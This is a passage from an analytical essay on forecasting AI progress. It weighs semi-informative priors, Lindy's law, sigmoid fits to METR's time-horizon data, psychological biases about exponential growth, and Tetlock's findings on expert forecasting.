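His 8% for 2036 is twice what the formula gives for N = 300 because he also counts trials in other units. Suppose the computing power used in AI research doubled 20 times between 1956 and 2021 and will double 10 more times by 2036. If each doubling is a trial, the next 15 years contain a third of all the trials. If each year is a trial, they contain less than a fifth. Davidson's central estimates were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted growth in the total work done by researchers and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. He gave each method a weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible:

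0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%

His full calculation also adjusts the weights for the failures so far and allows a 15% chance that serious efforts began only in 2000, but it gives almost the same result as this simple average. Even a forecast that uses almost no information about AI therefore depends on what its author holds constant. The forecast is 4% if every year of research has the same unknown chance of success, and 15% if every equal proportional increase in computing power does.

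Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the method treats research as a series of separate trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that explanation called the framework useless because there was never a clear "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that the assumption of separate trials is unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and the two gave very different chances in the early years but agreed within a factor of two after a few decades. He admits this doesn't show that every alternative would agree as closely. He also thought the near-term estimates were too high, because the method ignores how far the AI of 2021 fell short of AGI. It would also ignore any sign that AI was close to AGI.

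Davidson's best guesses for later dates were 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, well below Karnofsky's 50% and two-thirds. Moving from 8% to 10% for 2036 takes very little evidence. Moving from 13% to 50% for 2060 takes moderately strong evidence, about 7 times as likely if Karnofsky's claim is true as if it is false, and moving from 20% to two-thirds for 2100 takes evidence 8 times as likely.

### Who has to argue for "later than 2100"

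Karnofsky later told the economist Tyler Cowen that he didn't see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI this century much below a third. Cowen published the email on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. In it, Karnofsky described the angles from outside AI as basically a rebuttal of the idea that there is "a giant burden of proof". He based the one-third figure on analyses of computing power, expert surveys, forecasting sites and economic growth trends. He also thought there were hardly any specific arguments for a date after 2100.

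Someone who holds the status-quo default wouldn't feel obliged to supply an argument for it. Davidson's low-information method puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 5% to 35%, so they could accept the method in full and still start well below a third. Karnofsky's complaint about missing arguments counts against them only if the evidence on computing power and expert opinion is strong enough to meet the burden of proof, which is the point in dispute.

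In 2022 a red team, a group that looks for faults in an argument, examined a companion essay in which Karnofsky defended the same probabilities. The group found them reasonable and consistent with three of their sources: Davidson's method, a survey of AI experts and an estimate of the computing power needed to match human abilities. It fitted curves to each source's forecasts for 2036 and 2100. The curves put the chance of transformative AI at 8% to 25% by 2036, 11% to 42% by 2060 and 18% to 80% by 2100. The 2060 figures are all below Karnofsky's 50%, but the survey's own figure for that year was about 49%, so the curves are probably too low for the middle years.

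The group's main criticism was that Karnofsky hadn't explained how he got his numbers from his sources, or how much weight he gave each one. It also noted that six of the nine pieces he cited came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. The missing weights matter a great deal for 2100, because a reader who trusted only Davidson's method would stay near 20%, while one who trusted only the estimate from computing power would reach 80%.

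## How long a trend should be expected to last

Every exponential trend ends at some point, so forecasters who agree on which quantity to extrapolate must still estimate how long its growth will last. If they know nothing about the causes of the trend, they can base that estimate only on its age. With a good series of measurements, they might also hope to see a slowdown coming.

### Predicting duration from age

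In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He knew little about East–West relations, he recalls in *A grim reckoning* (Gott 1997), but he had no reason to think his visit came at a special moment in the wall's existence. There was therefore a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. The wall would have 24 years left if he was at the start of that middle half, and two years and eight months left if he was at the end. He told a friend, with 50% confidence, that it would last between those two figures, and it came down 20 years later.

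Gott published the general argument in the journal Nature as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose a process has lasted t years so far and will last T years in total. If the observer arrives at a random moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The process will last at least y more years if T is at least t + y, which means that the fraction is no larger than t/(t + y). A random number between 0 and 1 has exactly that chance of being so small, so:

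chance of lasting at least y more years = t ÷ (t + y)

The chance is one half when y equals t, so the median remaining life of the process equals its age. This is Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and the regulars at Lindy's Deli, though Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, is unsure whether the regulars had the same principle in mind.

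Alexander counts the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Its chance of lasting two more years is then 7/9, or 78%, and its chance of ending sooner is 22%, the figure he reports.

He describes another seven years as what to expect "on average", but seven is the median. The mean is infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly. Under the formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 10% chance of lasting more than 63 further years and a 1% chance of lasting more than 693. Ord points out that the median and the mean can't both always equal the age. If the mean does, the chance of lasting y more years is the square of the formula above. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is only 2.9 years. Gott's argument leads to the median version, but someone who quotes Lindy's law without specifying the version could mean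 a median of either 2.9 or seven years for this trend.

### When the trend began

The forecast also depends on the start date.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting seven more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 70% |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 8 | 20% | 53% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 50% |
| Speed-up in time horizons, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 22% |

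Alexander concedes that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice, and AI had been improving dramatically since at least GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models. But the rows describe different trends. The top one is about neural networks getting better at all, and the bottom one is about time horizons doubling about every three months. The bottom row fits Alexander's wording better, because he says the median should equal the time since the trend's last change. METR's estimate of the doubling time is less than half as long for models since 2024 as for models since 2019. If that speed-up is real, the last change was two years ago, and the median is two more years.

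The speed-up also shows that a trend can end by getting steeper. The 22% from Lindy's law is the chance of a change in either direction, so the chance of a stall is lower.

A young trend may be less likely to last, but if it is also fast, it needs less time to reach a given level. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would have to double about five times to reach one work-month. At the rate since 2019, that takes 2.7 years, and a seven-year-old trend has a 72% chance of lasting that long. At the rate since 2024, it takes 1.2 years, and a two-year-old trend has a 62% chance. The start date therefore affects the chance that AI will reach some worrying level much less than it affects how long the trend should be expected to last. Even if the fast trend ended, growth might continue at the older rate and reach the same level later.

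### The same rule applied to general AI

Lindy's law supports the status-quo default just as readily. Researchers have been trying to build general AI since 1956 without success. That 70-year absence of general AI has a 70/77, or 91%, chance of lasting another seven years. (Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial, gives the same figure.) Under Lindy's law, the trend has even odds of lasting the same seven years, until 2033.

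On this reckoning, general AI has a 9% chance of arriving by 2033, and the trend has a 50% chance of lasting until then. So if the trend does last, the chance of general AI by 2033 is at most 9/50, or 18%. Anyone who thinks seven more years of growth would have more than an 18% chance of producing general AI has to reject one of the two figures, and Lindy's law doesn't help in choosing which.

In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson found a worse problem with using the rule twice. Suppose play A has been running longer than play B. The state in which both are running is exactly as old as play B, so the rule gives it the same chance of lasting to any later date as play B alone. This implies that if play B is still running at that date, play A is certain to be running too, which is absurd.

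The same argument applies to AI. The trend has continued for seven years without general AI arriving, so by this reasoning there is a 50% chance that the trend will last until 2033 and general AI will not arrive by then. The trend alone has the same 50% chance of lasting until 2033, which implies that if it does, general AI is certain not to arrive by then. Two start dates are too little evidence for that conclusion.

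One of Weatherson's readers replied that a combination of two processes can't have the same spread of likely lifespans as each process alone, so the rule applies to the plays separately but not together. This removes the contradiction, but forecasters then need some other reason to apply the rule to one description of events rather than another. For example, "AI progress since 2019", "fast AI progress since 2024" and "no general AI since 1956" all accurately describe the present.

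### When age is a poor guide

Gott's formula assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, and he recognised that this is often untrue. Wedding guests come to see the beginning of the marriage, so they can't use its age to predict how long it will last. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Monton and Kierland, 2006) gives the example of a tourist in a park where every geyser erupts either for an hour or for many years. If the tourist's bus happens to pass a geyser that began erupting a few minutes ago, that is evidence that the eruption is the shorter kind. If the bus takes the tourist to watch an eruption begin, seeing the first few minutes isn't evidence, because the tourist would have seen them either way.

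People don't come across the AI trend at random either. They discuss METR's chart because it already shows years of steep growth. If a trend has to run for five years before anyone takes an interest, the formula should use the two years since then instead of all seven. The chance that the trend ends within two years then rises from 22% to 50%. A sigmoid also grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, so a trend may attract the most attention just as it begins to slow.

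In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) objects to the derivation of Gott's formula. He accepts that half of all the processes under way at any moment are in the first half of their lives, but argues that this applies to processes whose age is unknown. Once observers learn the age, they should start from how long such processes usually last and rule out lifespans shorter than that age. This gives Gott's formula only when the process has no typical lifespan, so that a life of ten minutes is as natural as one of ten thousand years.

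In 1999 Caves tested this on dogs. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 that each of the six over ten years old would die before reaching twice its age, with two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. By Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of living that long, so the bets would have been worth $3,000 to Gott on average. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott repeats that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. But a forecaster who asks about a seven-year-old AI trend has also singled out one case whose age is known.

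An exponential trend must have a typical lifespan. Taken literally, the rule gives the AI trend a 10% chance of lasting 63 more years. At the doubling time since 2019, that is 117 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by more than 10^35. Money, chips and electricity would run out long before then. Ord notes that such errors in the tail affect the median less than the mean, so these absurd long-range odds don't by themselves discredit the median estimate of seven years.

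Ord also gives the rule a better foundation than random arrival. Suppose the trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year, and every value up to some maximum is equally plausible at the start. Each year the trend survives is evidence against the high values. As the trend's age t grows, its chance of lasting y more years approaches t/(t + y), which is Gott's formula. The observer's estimate changes even though the trend's actual chance of ending stays the same.

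This version makes it clearer when the rule fails. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, the formula must be squared, and a seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years. If the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, Lindy's law no longer applies at all. The AI trend may be closer to the exponential case. Developers have been multiplying their spending every year, and if the risk of running short of money or electricity multiplies with it, a long record of growth is weak evidence that growth will continue for the next few years.

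Gott tested his rule by predicting how much longer things would last, using intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time. These run from 1/39 of a thing's age to 39 times its age. Ord reports that by 2016 the rule had been right for all 42 plays that had closed, out of the 44 running in New York in 1993, and for 94% of 313 world leaders. But Caves objects in his earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), that the intervals are so wide that anyone could match such a record without analysis. For the AI trend, the interval runs from about two months to 273 years.

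Both sides of this dispute prefer specific information where it exists. Gott recommends his formula mainly for things with no record of similar cases, and Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for people who treat AI as a black box. Monton and Kierland defend the weaker claim, without any exact formula, that people should often expect an older process to continue for longer. They would expect a marriage of many years to outlast one of a few weeks, although the formula gives implausible odds for both. For AI, this claim is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that growth will stop next month, but it gives much less support to any particular date years ahead.

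### Why early data don't show the bend

A forecaster with good measurements might hope to do without such rules and look for signs of slowing in the data. The difficulty is that a sigmoid's ceiling has almost no effect on its early growth. If E is the value that a pure exponential would have reached, a logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of K has the value:

x = E ÷ (1 + E/K)

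A logistic curve is only 1% below the matching exponential when the exponential is at 1% of the ceiling, and 9% below it when the exponential is at 10%. Making the ceiling ten times as high would raise the curve at the 10% point by only about 9%, so small measurement errors can change the fitted ceiling tenfold.

When the exponential E equals the ceiling K, the logistic curve is at half its ceiling, which is its inflection point, and exactly one doubling behind the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon extends roughly a factor of two each way. AI progress could therefore reach its inflection point while the newest model's measured horizon was still consistent with an unbroken exponential. Pooling several models narrows the uncertainty, but the forecaster has to estimate the original growth rate from the same noisy data, and a slightly slower exponential can look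 much like the beginning of a bend.

Sigmoids often fit past data very well, which makes them seem more reliable than they are. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that sigmoid forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. Data from the growth phase contain little information about the term that slows the curve down.

Epidemics are a useful test of forecasts that a trend will level off, because they do level off and the forecasts can be checked within weeks. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto in 2003, fitted a type of sigmoid to the case counts up to successive dates. The second wave reached its turning point on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the model estimated that the wave would total 223 cases, and with four more days of data, 271. By 6 June the estimate had settled at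 about 249. The researchers could detect turning points only five to ten days after they happened. The first wave had also levelled off before the second began, so even a correctly identified plateau was temporary.

Information from outside the curve can help in estimating when a trend will end. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers in Brazil fall sharply from May each year, so the researchers could infer that the turning point would probably come before May. When they fixed its date in advance, the estimates converged as data came in. For AI, the equivalent would be a fact about when chips, money or training data will run short, which people who reason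 from causes try to establish.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the paper from the University of Pennsylvania, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that METR's chart was consistent with growth that was about to level off. METR had considered a sigmoid and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and her co-authors' data came from METR, and they used the 15 of its 28 AI systems that had been the most capable of their time. They fitted the curve

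h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the system's release date, σ is the standard logistic curve, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing. They chose the values that made the average squared gap between the curve and METR's horizons as small as possible. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

Their other model, with separate curves for language models and reasoning, multiplies the two together. They tried sigmoids, exponentials and flexible curves made of joined polynomials for these factors. The sigmoid version put the inflection point for language models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The paper compares all the fits by their average squared error:

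| Curve | Quantity the fit optimised | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | squared error in the horizon | 27.37 |
| Two sigmoids | likelihood of the task results | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 339.93 |
| Two flexible curves | likelihood of the task results | 511.80 |
| Two exponentials | likelihood of the task results | 2,874.67 |

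The errors are evidently in squared minutes, so the single sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues say this isn't a fair comparison. The single sigmoid is the only curve in the table that they fitted to minimise the error used for the ranking. METR's fit used logarithms, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally at every horizon length. In squared minutes, only the longest horizons matter much. Predicting 2 minutes for a system with a true horizon of 2 seconds is wrong by a factor of 60 but adds only about 4 to the total, while missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225.

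The bottom row shows how much the method matters. The model with two exponential factors has more than eight times the error of METR's curve because the researchers fitted it to something else. If both were fitted to the same thing, it could not fit worse, because it can reproduce a single exponential by setting the contribution of reasoning close to zero. The sigmoid has one more adjustable number than the exponential, and an exponential is a sigmoid with a very distant ceiling. Even if both were fitted the same way, the sigmoid would therefore fit past data at least as well, whether or not the trend was about to bend. Ge and colleagues had too few systems to set some aside to test the forecasts.

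They supplement the fits with a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply one another. Suppose k technologies each follow their own sigmoid, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, their product grows exponentially at a rate proportional to k. Growth then slows as one technology after another levels off, and after the last inflection point the product stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from three units to two, then to one, and then to zero. The theorem is therefore compatible with long stretches of apparently exponential growth followed by a plateau.

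The plateau follows from the assumption that the number of technologies is fixed, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they built it in. They leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, and people who see the trend as a stack of S-curves disagree about the same question. The theorem also fits METR's recent data poorly. In the theorem, proportional growth can only slow down, while METR's estimated doubling times are shorter for recent models. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because its reasoning factor starts to matter only later, but this departs from the pattern in the theorem.

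Ge and colleagues call continued exponential improvement plausible. They say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### What later scores ruled out

The newest system in the data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. The data did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had listed at 5.3 hours in January. Later in February the longest horizon reached about 12 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

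These scores rule out the single sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 means the horizon could at most double from its level that month. That level was below the 5.3 hours of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months later, so the ceiling would be below 10.6 hours. The 12-hour score exceeded that within weeks of the paper's publication. Alexander puts the paper first in his list of sigmoids that people identified too early, and for this curve the criticism is fair.

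The two-sigmoid model is harder to dismiss because the February and March scores came too early to test its plateau. Its forecast stays close to METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only after that. The scores were higher than the model's near-term forecast, but they were also higher than METR's trend, which would have risen from 5.3 hours in November to only about 7 hours by February.

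Someone could refit the model to the new scores and get a later inflection point, much as the Toronto estimates moved with every few days of data. The model is therefore difficult to refute, and a predicted bend just beyond the latest data deserves little weight unless there is a reason to expect it other than the curve fit. A proper test needs scores for models released after July 2026, on tasks much longer than 16 hours.

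## Normalcy bias and the misjudgment of exponential growth

People on each side of this dispute often attribute the other side's default to a psychological error. Those who expect the trend to continue say that sceptics can't grasp compound growth, a complaint Schrittwieser makes in the title of his essay, or that they are like people who ignore a hurricane warning. Sceptics say that believers are drawn to dramatic stories and forget how rarely such stories come true. Psychologists have studied all these errors, though mostly with questions about disasters, loans and epidemics.

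### Disbelief after a warning

Normalcy bias is a term from disaster research. In a 1986 inventory of sociological findings, Thomas Drabek wrote that people's first response to a disaster warning is disbelief. In 1994, Haim Omer and Nahman Alon described the bias as underestimating how likely a disaster is, or how disruptive it would be.

The best-known findings on normalcy bias are about delay. Drabek reported in 2001 that when officials ask people to evacuate, most check with four or more sources before deciding. At least 70% of the survivors of the September 11 attacks talked to other people before they left. Neither figure shows that anyone reached the wrong conclusion. When most alarms are false, asking a colleague whether this one is real is sensible, although the delay can be fatal. The September 11 figure also comes only from people who got out, so it can't show whether talking made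 escape less likely. Writers often cite normalcy bias to explain why thousands of people stayed in New Orleans as Hurricane Katrina approached, but some people stay because they have no money or transport.

Popular articles often state that about 80% of people display normalcy bias in a disaster. The usual source is a 2013 io9 article by Esther Inglis-Arkell. Its sources include a study of deaths in the April 1991 Bangladesh cyclone, a book on civil protection, and Omer and Alon's paper. These differ so much in subject that it is unclear what the 80% is a percentage of. Writers also use the term "normalcy bias" for several behaviours, including freezing, carrying on with a routine, doubting the warning and refusing to leave, and a person can do one without the others. The 80% figure therefore deserves little weight. The finding that people look for confirmation before they act on a warning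 has better support.

### Growth that people underestimate

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity grows. In a classic 1975 experiment, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked for its value in 1979. The index was multiplying by about 2.72 a year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

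The second figure is more informative because errors compound too. Someone who estimated the yearly factor at 2.37 instead of 2.72, only 13% too low, would end up with half the right answer. To end up with a tenth of it, they would have to use a factor of about 1.7.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the experiment "seriously flawed" and presents it as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. By then other researchers had cited it at least 320 times. Researchers since the original experiment have repeatedly found the bias with other methods, but its size varies a great deal with how they ask the question.

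*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) reported that people in earlier experiments behaved as if they applied a constant growth factor that was too small, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. A person using exactly a fifth would multiply the pollution index by 1.22 a year and expect about 400 in 1979. The same error on METR's chart would turn a four-month doubling time into a 20-month one. Starting from 5.3 hours, the person would expect a time horizon of about 8 hours after a year, when the trend gives 42. As the paper's title indicates, showing people a longer series didn't help.

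People do much better when the question takes a different form. In a 1977 experiment, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, participants made considerably smaller errors when the series fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the statistically correct answer. A growing population, for instance, can also be presented as a shrinking amount of land per person. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares two ways of describing an epidemic. Participants started from 974 cases and estimated the total 30 days later, with one group given the daily growth rate and the other the doubling time.

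| Description of the growth | Median estimate | Correct answer | Share of participants with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

Giving people the doubling time brought their median estimate slightly above the correct answer for slow growth. For fast growth, it raised the median about 17-fold, but only to a quarter of the correct answer. Logarithmic charts, which show exponential growth as a straight line, also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a pandemic-era experiment with 122 participants, people badly underestimated growth on ordinary charts but came close to the target on logarithmic ones.

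Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that 83% of participants who learned the growth rate, and 91% of those who learned the doubling time, thought that other people would underestimate the number of cases. The participants then underestimated it themselves.

In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied the bias outside the laboratory. They defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*). They used an American survey of household finances that asked people what they would pay in total for $1,000 of furniture bought in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. If the total is $1,200, many people would call that 20% interest, but the rate is about 35%,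 because the borrower repays the loan gradually and owes only about $570 on average. Stango and Zinman found that households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between them. This is good evidence that mistakes about interest are associated with real financial decisions, but weaker evidence about forecasting, since most of the error in the furniture example comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks.

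### Early 2020

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, people could make both errors within a few weeks. *Use of Rapid Online Surveys to Assess People's Perceptions* reports that around the end of February 2020, the median American adult surveyed thought 100 people in the country had the virus. Of the adults surveyed, 61.0% of Americans and 71.7% of Britons thought it would kill at most 500 people in their country by the end of the year, but the US death toll by then was 336,802.

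These answers look like normalcy bias, but they could also come from exponential growth bias. Someone who expected life to go on as usual would have given a low number, and so would someone who took the virus seriously but assumed cases would grow by a constant amount instead of multiplying.

An experiment from the following month isolated the second error. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Their estimates followed too straight a line, rather than being too low throughout. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did.

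In another study, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked them to forecast the number 15 days ahead. Participants who worked through the period in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who forecast the final number directly. They were also more willing to support restrictions. Earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct, and Lammers and colleagues suggest people were more ready to learn this time because the threat was personal and constantly in the news.

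But the correction also relied on extrapolation. In a further study, they told participants that the number of patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". That was accurate for the previous weeks but not for the weeks that followed. The United States had about 200,000 reported cases at the end of March. Ten more doublings would have brought the total to 205 million by the end of April, more than half the population, but the actual figure was just over one million. A linear forecast, which psychologists count as the error, would have been far more accurate. Reported cases were rising by about 25,000 a day at the end of March, and the same daily increase through April would have brought the total to about 950,000.

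Growth slowed partly because people stayed at home, so the failure of the steep forecast doesn't show that the warning was foolish. A warning can look exaggerated afterwards because people heeded it. The failure does show that forecasters need to know what might stop the growth as well as how it compounds.

People who knew about epidemics made better forecasts, though not good ones. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts were more accurate than even the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes five surveys of experts in the United States between 16 March and 4 May. Their combined forecasts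 for deaths in 2020 ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, all too low. But every survey's 90% interval included the true figure, and on 16 March the experts gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. Neither default would have produced that forecast, which required knowledge of how epidemics spread and end.

### Errors in the other direction

Other biases lead people to expect too much change. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also exaggerated particular causes, which the paper attributes partly to how often people hear about them and how easily they remember or imagine them. Telling participants to avoid these errors didn't help. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that people overestimate the chance of an AI takeover for the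 same reason, since novels and films have made it easy to imagine. People may likewise underestimate the many ways AI could have a disappointing decade, because few films depict them.

People also neglect base rates, judging a case by its vivid details rather than by how often such cases turn out that way. The buyers of cheap "Yes" shares on Kalshi may be doing this. Professional forecasters make this mistake too, since experts have often predicted more change than occurred.

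Yet psychologists have also documented the opposite mistake. In an experiment that Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mainly red bag at 70% to 80%. The correct answer is about 97%, because each red chip in excess of the blue ones multiplies the odds by 7/3, and four of them give odds of about 30 to 1. Edwards called this conservatism: people revise their beliefs in the right direction, but too little. A defender of the trend could argue that sceptics likewise revise their beliefs too little after each new METR score.

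Whether people look biased depends partly on the research programme. The Association for Psychological Science reports that experimenters before the 1970s found that people's judgments matched rational models fairly well, while later experimenters in the tradition of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented a long list of systematic errors. Anyone who wants to blame an opponent's forecast on a bias can therefore find one, whichever way the forecast leans.

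### What a charge of bias proves

A bias can explain why someone holds a belief, but the belief may still be true. For example, a security guard who never checks noises because he assumes they are harmless is badly biased, but his assumption is nearly always correct.

Showing that someone is biased reduces how much their opinion counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that some AI system will reach a one-month time horizon by a certain date, then lowers it to 20% because a colleague doubts it. If the reader later learns that the colleague dismisses every forecast of this kind, the doubt was not evidence, so the reader should return to 30% but has no reason to go higher.

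The experiments on exponential growth support an even narrower criticism of AI sceptics. Participants usually had to assume that the growth would continue, and they miscalculated the result. Most sceptics dispute that assumption. Someone who expects growth to stop next year because the money will run out may be wrong about the money, but has not miscalculated exponential growth. In 2013 the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers suggested that discounting steep trends may be sensible, because many real trends level off.

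Exponential growth bias is a fair charge against people who accept the growth rate but misjudge where it leads. If a 16-hour time horizon doubled every four months for three years, it would grow 512-fold to about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Someone who accepts those premises but still expects AI in three years to be a slightly better assistant has probably not done the multiplication. Normalcy bias is a fair charge against someone who dismisses a warning without looking at it, but not against someone who examined the evidence and found it weak.

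Forecasters can correct bad intuitions about compounding by doing the calculation. They can state the doubling time and how long they expect growth to last, work through the period one doubling at a time, and plot the result on a logarithmic scale. This removes one source of disagreement, but it doesn't show how long the growth will actually last, and people who are good at multiplication may trust the answer too much.

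No published study appears to have measured either bias in people's judgments about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example" of humanity failing to understand exponential growth, but it extrapolates the trend and does not test what people believe. It projects that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, while conceding that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. GPT-4's time horizon, as measured by METR, is 4 minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 330 hours, or two months of work. That would be a very large increase in the length of tasks, but not a 5,000-fold increase in ability.

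A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people METR's chart and ask what the horizon would be in three years if the trend continued, and how likely the trend is to continue. Wrong answers to the first question would reveal exponential growth bias. Most of the disagreement about AI is over the second question, which has no correct answer yet.

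## How the two defaults have done outside AI

Forecasters in politics, economics and technology have relied on both defaults for decades, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. The best evidence comes from studies that scored many forecasts by the same rule. Stories about individual forecasts are easier to find, but they are a biased sample because people usually tell them when the forecast failed.

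### Experts against simple rules

The best-known study is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock, a psychologist, recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. For almost 20 years he collected their probability forecasts on topics that, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), ranged from the stability of multi-ethnic states to economic growth. A typical question had three possible answers. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

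Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* puts the number of forecasts at some 28,000, while Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* puts it at 82,361. The second number is almost three times the first, probably because it counts the probability for each of the three answers separately.

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rules. The crudest gave each answer a one-third chance. Base-rate rules gave each answer a probability equal to how often it usually occurs, which favours the status quo where change is rare. Extrapolation rules predicted that the recent past of the particular case would continue, so they predicted further change if there had been change. The most elaborate were statistical models that estimated how a variable depended on its own earlier values and on other variables.

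The experts did slightly better than assigning equal chances to every outcome and clearly better than a group of undergraduates. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the average forecaster beat or tied some of the algorithms. But Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that simple extrapolation from the individual case beat every group of humans in the book's main comparison, and the statistical models did better still.

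This result supports "more of the same", but it doesn't clearly distinguish between the two defaults. For example, the middle answer to the growth question fits both, since an unchanged growth rate is also a continuing trend in output.

LeCompte reports that the experts gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that specialists made this error more than well-informed people from other fields. The worst were those Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. "Foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories, more often predicted modest change or none, and were more accurate.

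One of Tetlock's experiments suggests a reason. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them put probabilities on detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Collins reports that these probabilities, which should have added up to 1, added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among the foxes. LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was larger when the scenario involved change. Someone who works out in detail how an upheaval might happen can therefore become too confident that it will.

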